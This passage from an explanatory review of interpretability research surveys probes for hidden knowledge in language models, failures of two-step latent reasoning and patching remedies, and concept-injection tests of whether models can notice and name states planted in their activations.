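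The probes also had the advantage of learning from many labelled comparisons, while the models saw one. Ordinary fine-tuning, which gives a model similar help, reduced the average gap from 39 percentage points to 5. Most of the original gap therefore reflects what the models had learned to do with the information, which a modest amount of training on the task could change.

Yuchi and colleagues then added the probe's loss to the fine-tuning objective:

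total loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

The probe read a layer 90% of the way up the network. Training now used the probe's errors to adjust the model's weights too, which pushed the earlier layers towards making the comparison easier to decode. Average accuracy rose by another 3.22 points, which removed 38% of the remaining errors. The effect varied a lot between models. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen improved from 84.1% to 95.2%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell slightly, from 96.4% to 95.8%.

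This result links better internal encoding to better answers, but it doesn't show that the answers depend on the direction the probe found. The probe's loss gives the model extra training on the same labels, which alone could improve its answers. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not alter hidden states during inference, the kind of edit that showed what information the Othello model used.

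### How much can one learn from the output?

The size of a gap depends on how well the researcher uses the model's output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used fifty questions to compute the average hidden state for correct answers minus the average for incorrect ones. They then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along that direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this method was 9.7 to 32 percentage points more accurate than a score based on outputs. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 46% to 59%.

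The output score was the average log probability of an answer's tokens, given the question but not the other options, so it depends partly on how natural the wording is. A fairer method would show the model all the options and compare its scores for the letters A to D. Some of the gain on ARC may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. A direction fitted on TruthfulQA raised accuracy on it by at least 38 points, while one fitted on ARC raised it by 4.8 to 12.9 points in the three smallest models. The TruthfulQA direction could be picking up something specific to that dataset, such as cautious wording in the correct answers.

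Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger baseline from five kinds of information: the answer's identity, its length and format, its text, the question, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They trained a classifier on each kind and another to combine the five scores. They then added a hidden-state probe's score and measured the gain in AUC for detecting errors. This resembles conditional probing, except that the baseline uses the output and the question instead of the word.

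The two tasks came from cybersecurity. In the first, the model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if the number didn't exist. The second was a multiple-choice test.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
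| Llama-3.1-8B, catalogue numbers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically reliable, so hidden states did add information. But the AUC of 0.9438 from hidden states alone is a very misleading measure of how much they added, since the gain over the baseline was only 0.0016.

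The tiny gains on catalogue numbers reflect the task more than the hidden states. The same number could appear in both the training and the test data, and for Qwen a classifier given only the number reached an AUC of 0.9826, which left almost no room for improvement. The four gains are more alike when measured as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect 1.0, ranging from 14% to 24%.

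The largest gain, 0.0596, was measured on the multiple-choice test against a baseline that included only the option Llama chose. Llama often explained its choice, and adding the full response to the baseline reduced the gain to 0.0387. So part of the information that seemed to be internal was in the text Llama had written.

A baseline of this kind measures something different from Gekhman's. It includes classifiers trained on labelled questions and answers, which can learn that the model is often wrong on certain topics, or that certain answers are often wrong, even if the model's own probabilities don't reflect this. It therefore shows what hidden states add for an outside observer who has studied the model's past errors and may know more about its reliability than its answers express.

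Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that a simple control for the model's confidence removed an average of 60.3% of a probe's signal across 14 models. The remaining signal varied with the model's architecture and training, and Carmichael could not recover it from the output.

### Hard questions, familiar questions and rough labels

A probe that predicts a model's errors may be detecting which questions are difficult. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tests for this with baselines that include the category of the question, which largely determines how often the models are right. Hidden states improved predictions of correctness over these baselines by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between test runs. The paper argues that a model has to encode whether it will refuse to answer,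 because refusing is its own decision, but need not encode whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on the world.

Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation, and this can change the conclusion. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass a text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still helped distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. This supports Gekhman's decision to compute K separately for each question. It also means that a small gain across questions doesn't rule out a real signal within them.

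The false statements can also be too easy to detect. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on true and false statements and concluded that a model's internal state reveals when it is lying. Many of their false statements came from random substitutions, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result and then made the test harder in two steps.

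They first replaced the random substitutions with false statements that were plausible by the model's own probabilities. For the best layer of Llama 2-7B, average accuracy fell from 82.8% on the original statements to 74.5% on the new ones, or 76.9% when they also trained the probe on statements of the new kind. The probe still worked when the false statements were as probable as the true ones, so it was not merely detecting improbable text.

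On answers that the models had written to trivia questions, the probe's average accuracy fell to 56.2–59.4% for Llama, depending on the layer, and to 55.5–58.3% for another model, OPT-6.7B. Choosing a better cut-off did not help.

This doesn't rule out hidden knowledge, because Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts. That gave them correct and incorrect answers to the same question, but it also selected facts on which the model was inconsistent. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions that the model normally answered correctly, so that its hidden states would be more likely to contain the relevant information. Their test questions also had the same four forms as the training questions. Even so, their probe's accuracy on balanced answers was 64.0%, not far above 59.4%. The two groups disagree more about how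 to interpret a modest success than about how well probes work.

Probes can also fail when the form of the answers changes. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question, then used the direction fitted on ARC to pick one. ARC's answers are short and uniform, while the generated answers varied in length and wording. The picked answer was correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have scored 46.7%.

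An easy way to label answers is to check whether they match the reference word for word. On questions about spouses in Gekhman's data, this recognized only 20% of the correct answers. A probe trained on such labels could learn to detect whether an answer has the reference's format rather than whether it is true. Villuri and colleagues found that rough correctness labels can themselves create a probe signal, which persists even when the probe is tested on other data.

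The language model that labelled Gekhman's answers did much better. In a human check, 91% to 100% of the answers it marked correct were right, depending on the question type. Label errors matter more for the claim about answers the tested model never wrote than for average K, because one wrong label can create or destroy a perfect ranking.

### Recognizing an answer and producing it

Better labels and baselines would not settle the disagreement about what counts as knowledge. To calculate K, researchers give the model answers to read. The probe's input is the hidden state after "Volvo Buses" has entered the text, but the model has to write its answer from the hidden state at the end of the question. The first state could contain a signal that the answer fits even if the second contains nothing that points to "Volvo Buses". People often recognize a name they could not recall, and most of us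 would say they know it in some sense.

The output score most comparable to the probe is the model's own judgement of a proposed answer, because the model has read the answer in both cases. This was also the best output score in the study. For Llama, the probe's advantage was 14% over this judgement and considerably larger over the probability of writing the answer. Much of Llama's apparent hidden knowledge can therefore be obtained by asking the model to check an answer.

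A high K also doesn't guarantee that the top-scoring answer is correct. Suppose a probe ranks one incorrect answer first, then two correct ones, then two more incorrect ones. It orders four of the six pairs correctly, so K is 4/6, but its top answer is wrong. K would fall to 3/6 if the probe ranked one correct answer first and the other last, even though its top answer would then be correct.

When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% for the model's default answer to 23.7%. Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, gained only one percentage point. Average accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates, but that requires someone who already knows the answer.

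## Two-step questions: information that arrives too late

A language model can fail to answer a question even when it stores every fact the answer depends on. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then his spouse as Yoko Ono. Language models often get such prompts wrong although they correctly complete both "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is".

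The model has to do both steps in one pass through its layers, because the next token should begin Yoko Ono's name. "Imagine" is the first token at which the model has enough information to identify the performer. If all goes well, early layers turn the hidden state there into one that encodes Lennon. Attention then carries this information to the last token, "is", and later layers find his spouse. But each layer has its own weights, so some layers may be unable to do the second step. Suppose only layers 5 to 15 can do it. If the hidden state encodes Lennon by layer 8, layers 9 to 15 can still do the second step. If it encodes him only at layer 18, a probe can still decode this information, but the layers that could have used it have already run.

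Written reasoning avoids this problem. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the next pass at the first layer, like any other text. Researchers who study the problem therefore make models answer immediately.

Even recent models are unreliable under that condition. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability only begins to appear in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

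Models combine facts much better when the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on facts they could recall. Without the facts in the prompt, the models combined two of them correctly 37% to 64% of the time. When the prompt included the facts under invented names, the models were right at least 94% of the time, even on three-step questions. This may be because any layer can attend to facts in the prompt, while a fact stored in the weights is available only in the layers that store it.

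### Finding John Lennon in the hidden states

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model can finish the first step too late for the second. They built 82,020 two-step prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

A model could get some of these prompts right without taking both steps. It might output "Yoko Ono" because she is a famous spouse, or because her name often appears near the song's title. The researchers therefore gave each model two shortened versions of every prompt, in this case "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If either version produced the right answer, they discarded the prompt for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of the prompts. They then compared prompts that a model completed correctly with prompts that it got wrong even though it completed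 each step correctly when tested separately.

They used Patchscopes to look for Lennon. They took the state at "Imagine" from every layer, inserted each one at every layer while the model processed a prompt that invites a description, and sampled three descriptions each time. If at least one described Lennon, they counted him as decodable at the layer the state came from. The table gives the results for LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers. Each layer number is the average first layer at which decoding worked.

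| What Patchscopes decoded | Correct prompts | Incorrect prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Middle entity (Lennon) at "Imagine" | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 |
| Middle entity (Lennon) at "is" | 37%, layer 14.3 | 25%, layer 15.3 |
| Answer (Yoko Ono) at "is" | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |

The middle entity was decodable at "Imagine" equally often whether the model succeeded or failed, so its presence there can't explain the failures. In the failures it appeared three layers later on average, as the hypothesis predicts. The evidence from the other models is weaker. The middle entity appeared later in the failures in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them, and slightly earlier in the other two. Across all six, it was decodable at "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of correct cases and 41% to 78% of incorrect ones.

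Biran and colleagues also found that information tended to leave "Imagine" earlier when the model answered incorrectly, perhaps before it had completed the first step. They tested this by blocking attention from the last token to "Imagine" in several layers at a time and checking whether the output changed. For prompts the model had answered correctly, the change had to make the answer wrong, while for prompts it had answered incorrectly, any change in the text counted. This looser criterion could make the transfer seem earlier for the incorrect answers.

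### Copying a late state back to an earlier layer

If the second step fails because Lennon appears in too late a layer, the model might succeed if he appeared in an earlier one. Biran and colleagues tested this with a form of patching they call back-patching. They ran the prompt, saved the hidden state of one token at a late layer, and ran the prompt again with that state inserted at an earlier layer, so the model had more layers left to use the information.

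Back-patching at "Imagine" corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model. At "is", it corrected between 36% and 62%. The widely quoted 66% is the result for Pythia 6.9B.

These figures are upper limits, because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the source is later than the target. If each pair had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 63% of the prompts. Real attempts aren't independent, since neighbouring layers hold similar states. The successes clustered in certain layers, which suggests that many weren't accidents. But the experiment had no control in which the inserted state came from an unrelated prompt, so the number of accidental successes is unknown.

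Choosing the best pair for each prompt also requires knowing the answer in advance. Under the same rule, an answer that was already correct counted as preserved if at least one pair left it correct, which is why back-patching appeared to preserve 100% of these answers. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not a practical way to improve answers.

A fairer test would choose a pair of layers on one set of questions, apply it to others and compare it with a control. Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, did this with arithmetic on days of the week. The model, SmolLM3-3B, was right 96% of the time when counting forward once from a given day, but only 36% when doing so twice. Guessing would give 14%. Serval screened 78 pairs of layers on 210 questions and retested the best two. The control inserted a state from another question with a different answer.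 The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the model was with the right state than with the control.

| Run | Layer 16 to 13 | Layer 19 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 questions used for screening | +7.7 | +1.4 |
| Second run, 420 questions | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Third run, the original 210 questions | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Third run, 420 new questions | +8.6 | −1.0 |

The advantage never reached 9 points, and the pair that did better in the first run did worse in the second. Serval concludes that effects of this size don't reliably indicate where a model computes the second step. The test doesn't refute Biran's result, because it used a different model, its task involved calculation more than recall, and its percentages cover all questions rather than only failures. But it shows that back-patching may achieve little when the layers are fixed in advance.

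### What the later layers have learned

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that later layers can lack a fact in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step questions. The model later answered new two-step questions correctly if the second fact had appeared in such questions during training. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued.

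This happens because learning a single fact doesn't require the upper layers to look it up. When a model learns "The spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono", the lower layers can find Yoko Ono, and the upper layers only have to output her name. In the small model, a linear map from layer 5 reproduced the final hidden state almost perfectly for single facts, but not for two-step questions. When Zhang and colleagues gave the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, so that the model could use each fact twice in one pass, it generalized to all four kinds of two-step question.

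Timing can't be the whole explanation in larger models, though. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled at least 97% of these facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two of them. The researchers then copied the hidden state of the entity named in the question from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the biomedical chains rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. When the copied state came from an unrelated fact, accuracy was 19.4%.

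The best target layers were in the middle of the network, while the best source layers were either early or late. Moving an early state forward skips whatever the layers in between would have done to it, which sometimes helps even though the model gets no extra layers to process it. Dai and colleagues conclude that information can be present early enough but still not reach the middle layers in a form they can use.

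Longer questions also complicate the order of the steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was decodable at the last token by layer 4.2 on average, but the first middle entity was not decodable at its own token until layer 5.6. The model may be producing likely answers from the end of the question before it has processed the beginning. On two-step questions, the order was as expected, with the middle entity at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1.

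### A new fact that the model can state but not build on

Fine-tuning makes two-step failures especially easy to produce. Suppose we fine-tune a model to name David Bowie as the performer of Imagine. It should then complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Iman". Typically it will output "David Bowie" when prompted for the performer, but complete the two-step prompt with "Yoko Ono" or with "David Bowie" again.

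*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives real examples of both mistakes. A model had learned that gelato comes from Portugal, but it named Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. After learning that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, it gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country. The models in the study recalled 97% to 100% of their new facts and already knew 86% to 91% of the facts needed for the second step.

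An earlier paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that models could not combine two newly trained facts but could sometimes combine a new fact with one from pretraining. Shi studied the easier case, combining a new fact with one from pretraining.

#### The layers that need the middle entity

Shi first looked for the layers in which the second step draws on the middle entity. In our example, this means taking the original model's hidden state for "John Lennon" from the neutral sentence "This is about John Lennon" and inserting it, one layer at a time, at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine" in the two-step prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, inserting the state between layers 2 and 10 raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, while inserting it at late layers hardly helped. Writing the entity's name in the prompt gave 34%.

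To find the layer after which the entity is no longer needed, Shi ran a second experiment that cut all attention from later tokens to the phrase, from a given layer to the top. The model kept 86% of its correct answers when the cut began at layer 22 and 99% when it began at layer 24. So in this model the entity has to be in place by about layer 10, and later tokens use it until about layer 24. Shi calls this range the reading window.

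Ordinary fine-tuning usually left the old entity in the window. At layer 24, the hidden state at the phrase was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before training and in only 38% afterwards. The model had learned to output "David Bowie", but its hidden state at "the performer of Imagine" usually still resembled the state for Lennon.

Shi then tested whether this was what caused the errors, by patching in both directions:

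- In fine-tuned models based on Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the state at the phrase with the original model's state for the new entity raised accuracy from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.
- In models trained with Shi's new method, putting the old entity back lowered accuracy from between 51% and 53% to between 12% and 31%.

These tests are much stronger than back-patching because Shi inserted a specified entity, used a range of layers identified on other questions, and included controls with the wrong entity. The tests show that the fine-tuned model can still take the second step when it receives the right middle entity in the right form.

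#### Training the phrase to match the entity

Shi's training method, called LEGIBLE, makes that replacement permanent. Let h be the hidden state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" in the model being trained, and let e be the original model's state for "David Bowie" in "This is about David Bowie", both at layer 24. The method adds a penalty for the distance between them:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

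A second penalty, L_keep, holds the states for similar phrases, such as "the performer of Bohemian Rhapsody", where they were before training. Without it, the new fact could spread to other songs. The total is

L = L_text + 3 (L_read + L_keep)

where L_text is the usual loss on sentences that state the new fact. The method uses no two-step questions in training.

The main test had 213 questions in which the model had to combine a newly trained first fact with a second fact it already knew. For comparison, Shi asked each original model the same questions about the true facts, such as the spouse of the real performer of Imagine.

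| Accuracy on the 213 questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning with added reasoning examples | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Original model, true facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Training on examples of reasoning with the new fact did not reliably help, which fits Shi's view that the problem is how training stores the fact, not a lack of reasoning ability. With LEGIBLE, models combined new facts more often than facts from pretraining. That comparison is only approximate, since a question about Bowie's spouse may be easier or harder than one about Lennon's.

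The scoring was also generous, since a response counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, in either of two versions of the question. Under a stricter rule that rejected responses naming the middle entity or the old answer, the figures for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 15% for ordinary fine-tuning, 35% for the original model and 50% for LEGIBLE, but the order stayed the same. Familiar wording doesn't explain the gain either, because accuracy was 69% on questions that contained none of the phrases used in training.

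*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) introduced a test that uses invented people with real workplaces and favourites. On this test, Llama-3-8B scored 17% after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with LEGIBLE. It scored 67% when the question named the real entity. Qwen2.5-7B lost about a third of the similar facts it had previously learned when trained with LEGIBLE, and more than half with ordinary fine-tuning.

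### Position and format

Even in the right layer, information helps only if it is at a token that later computation reads from. Dai and colleagues compared positions by patching each in turn. The average recovery score was 0.64 at the entity's own tokens, 0.40 at the last token, 0.14 at a random token and 0.05 at the start of the prompt. Shi had the same problem when designing the training phrases. An early version used phrases such as "the continent where the country is located" and moved the state at "located" towards the new entity. On some three-step questions, the model then answered "located". Switching to phrases that ended in a noun raised accuracy on those questions from 69% to 92%.

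Format matters just as much. Shi repeated the training with the same layer, phrases and penalty weight, but changed the state that the phrase had to match. Matching the output readout's weights for the entity's name, the direction that makes the model more likely to say it, gave 22% to 23% accuracy across the three models, below ordinary fine-tuning. Matching the name's input vector gave 25% to 27%. A state taken from a prompt in which the model was about to repeat the name worked much better, at 49% to 67%. That state also makes the model say the name, but unlike the readout's weights, it includes the model's representation of the entity.

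A probe for one format can therefore miss information stored in another. Shi applied the logit lens to 1,302 books whose authors Qwen2.5-7B knew. At the end of prompts like "The book was written by", the author was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for 78% of the books. At the end of phrases like "the person who wrote the book", the author was in the top ten for at most 0.1% of the books at any layer from 8 to 26. A middle entity may never take the form that the logit lens detects, even when the model later uses it.

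Where a fact is stored limits its use in the second step too. AlphaEdit, another method for changing what a model knows, writes a new fact into the early layers that process the subject's name. Suppose we use it to give John Lennon a different spouse. The edit takes effect when a prompt mentions Lennon, but the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" doesn't mention him, and by the time the model has identified him, it is past those layers. In Shi's tests, AlphaEdit's accuracy was between 6% and 12% when the new fact belonged to the second step, and between 30% and 58% when it belonged to the first step and the prompt named its subject.

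The same problem may affect facts that models learn in pretraining. Shi used LEGIBLE to train Qwen2.5-7B on facts it had already learned. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89% on two-step questions whose second step was absent from this training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered accuracy to 57%.

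## Injected concepts: can a model notice and name them?

A question about a model's own internal state is harder to check than the earlier questions about grammar, games, numbers or facts, because the model can answer it correctly without drawing on that state. Its training data contain many descriptions of people's thoughts, which it can imitate regardless of what is happening in its layers. It can also infer a likely answer from the conversation. For example, if a model says it is thinking about the sea after discussing the sea with a user, anyone who read the conversation could have guessed that answer.

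Concept injection removes that clue. The researcher adds a vector for a chosen concept to the model's hidden states and asks the model whether it detects anything. The text is the same with and without the injection, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the change to the hidden states. The Othello experiments also used steering, but here it tests whether the model can report the edit.

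### Lindsey's test

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in October 2025, ran this test on nine Claude models. To make a vector for "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the hidden state just before the reply. He then subtracted the average state for the same prompt with other words:

v_bread = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

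The subtraction removes what the prompts share, such as being requests for information. Lindsey did this for 50 words, including "algorithms", "dust" and "secrecy".

The test prompt introduces a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. After the model replies "Ok", the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the answer. A trial counts as a success only if the answer is coherent, names the right concept and claims detection before mentioning the concept.

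Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way up the network. In 100 control trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The underlying false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far too low to explain the successes, which also required naming the concept.

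The rule about order matters because an injected concept tends to appear in the model's output, where the model can read it. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Opus 4.1 first wrote that it detected nothing, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. When the concept was "ocean", it wrote that it detected no thought and that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the whole answer was about the concept.

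An injected vector might simply make the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, which would produce the same pattern as detection. Control trials can't rule this out because they contain no injection. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which Opus 4.1 normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. He also tested whether the model might say "yes" only because that let it talk about the concept. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept of its choice if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

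The same check gives a different result in a small model. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift towards "yes" on these questions fully explained the shift on the question about injected thoughts. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also found that the yes-or-no test could not distinguish detection of the injection from a general preference for "yes" in Llama 3.1 8B. It then injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, a question that a preference for "yes" does not help answer. The model could tell to some extent, but only when the concept was injected in early layers.

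### Four criteria and a planted word

Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, rather than through text the model has already written. Finally, the description must come from a metacognitive representation, an internal record that the model is in that state.

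The fourth criterion is meant to exclude cases like this one. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in the model registered a thought about love before the word was produced.

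Lindsey did not test this criterion directly, but he offers indirect evidence. The answer "yes" is not a translation of the "bread" vector into words. To answer "yes" after an injection and "no" otherwise, the model must compute something about its state, such as whether that state fits the context.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 about its output instead of its thoughts. He showed it a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector while the model processed the earlier sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the vector after the planted word did not have this effect. Opus 4.1 therefore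 seems to compare what it appears to have said with states it computed before the reply.

This effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network and absent at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that the model has several narrow mechanisms for monitoring its own states rather than a single general one.

### How an injection turns "no" into "yes"

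*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates the mechanism behind detection in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. The model detected about 39% of injections at layer 37, across 500 concepts, and raised no false alarms.

The researchers measured detection and naming separately. To test naming, they started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let it fill in the concept, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would claim detection on its own. Detection worked best when they injected the concept into middle layers, while naming improved as they moved the injection towards the last layers. Later injections would make naming easier if it mostly means reading out the injected vector, since they are closer to the output.

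A single direction that favours "yes" can't explain detection. If the model said "yes" only when w · v exceeded a positive threshold, where v is the injected vector and w a fixed direction, then v and −v could never both trigger detection, because one of them would have a negative score whenever the other passed. But when Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, both the difference and its opposite triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs.

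They traced the computation with transcoders, which are substitutes for the small network in each layer, trained to reproduce its output using units that are easier to interpret. Two groups of these units, or features, stood out:

- **Gates**, mostly in layers 45 to 61, push the answer towards "no". They are most active when there is no injection.
- **Evidence carriers**, concentrated just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Each responds to certain directions. Some are tied to a topic, such as geological terms for "granite", while others respond to interjections and similar turns in informal text.

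A simplified case shows why two stages are useful. Let x be the strength, positive or negative, of an injection along some direction. One carrier computes max(0, x) and another computes max(0, −x), so their sum is |x|. A gate equal to 1 − |x| is then most active when nothing has been injected, and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger in either direction.

Editing the gates confirmed their role. Resetting the top 200 gates to their values from a run without an injection reduced detection of injected concepts from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into an ordinary one made the model answer "yes" in up to 25.1% of cases. Resetting the features that most strongly favoured "yes" had no clear effect. The model therefore answers "yes" mainly because an injection switches off its default "no". Resetting the gates lowered the forced naming rate only from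 57.7% to 46.2%, so most of the information about the concept reaches the output through other parts of the model.

There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them matters much. Resetting all the carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, point out that transcoder features may not match the model's own computation exactly. They looked for attention heads in a task that a model can't solve through a bias toward answering yes. They give the model a prompt with ten labelled tokens and inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model must give the label or answer "none". Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B found the right position 54%, 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These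 figures are for concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, and LLaMA often named a position when nothing had been injected. When the injected vectors were random but of the same size, accuracy was below chance.

In each model, a group of 32 middle-layer attention heads influenced whether the model answered with a position or "none", and one or two later heads helped select the position. Macar and colleagues had found no individual head that mattered, perhaps because their task was different. In their task, the injection also reaches the last token, where the model forms its answer, whereas in the newer task attention has to bring the information there from an earlier token.

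### Preference training and the default "no"

Without post-training, Gemma3-27B reported detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials with no injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. Lindsey found the same for Claude base models, none of which reported detecting a thought more often in trials with an injection than in trials without one.

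Macar and colleagues studied when the ability to detect injected concepts appears during training. They used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses, it still gave many false alarms. The ability appeared with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They then trained the supervised fine-tuned version further on 5,000 preference pairs. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

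| Training of OLMo-3.1-32B | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official version after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Official version after DPO | +9.8 |
| Further training by imitating preferred responses | −13.5 |
| Further training with DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

The negative values mean that the model claimed to detect a thought more often when none had been injected than when one had. The effect seems to depend on the contrast between good and bad responses, since imitating the good ones was not enough. It persisted when any one domain was removed from the training data, so the pairs did not need to cover any particular subject. In Gemma, the gates' characteristic response to injections was also much weaker before post-training. A stricter threshold for "yes" would normally lower both detections and false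 alarms, so post-training did more than make the base model cautious. Macar and colleagues did not find out how post-training creates the gates.

Post-training also hides some of the ability to detect injected concepts, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction in Gemma's hidden states that controls refusals raised detection at a lower injection strength from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

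Training one vector and adding it permanently to the output of one layer's network gave a cleaner improvement. The vector was trained on 400 concepts, with a correct report as the target for injected trials and a denial for the rest. On 100 new concepts, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming a concept rose by 54.7 points, still without false alarms. The added vector is the same on every trial, so it can't itself distinguish an injected trial from a control, or "bread" from "dust". The rest of the network must already have carried that information, and Gemma's default answers greatly understated it. However, the trained vector may change how the information reaches the answer, because with it the main gate contributed less and features in later layers contributed more.

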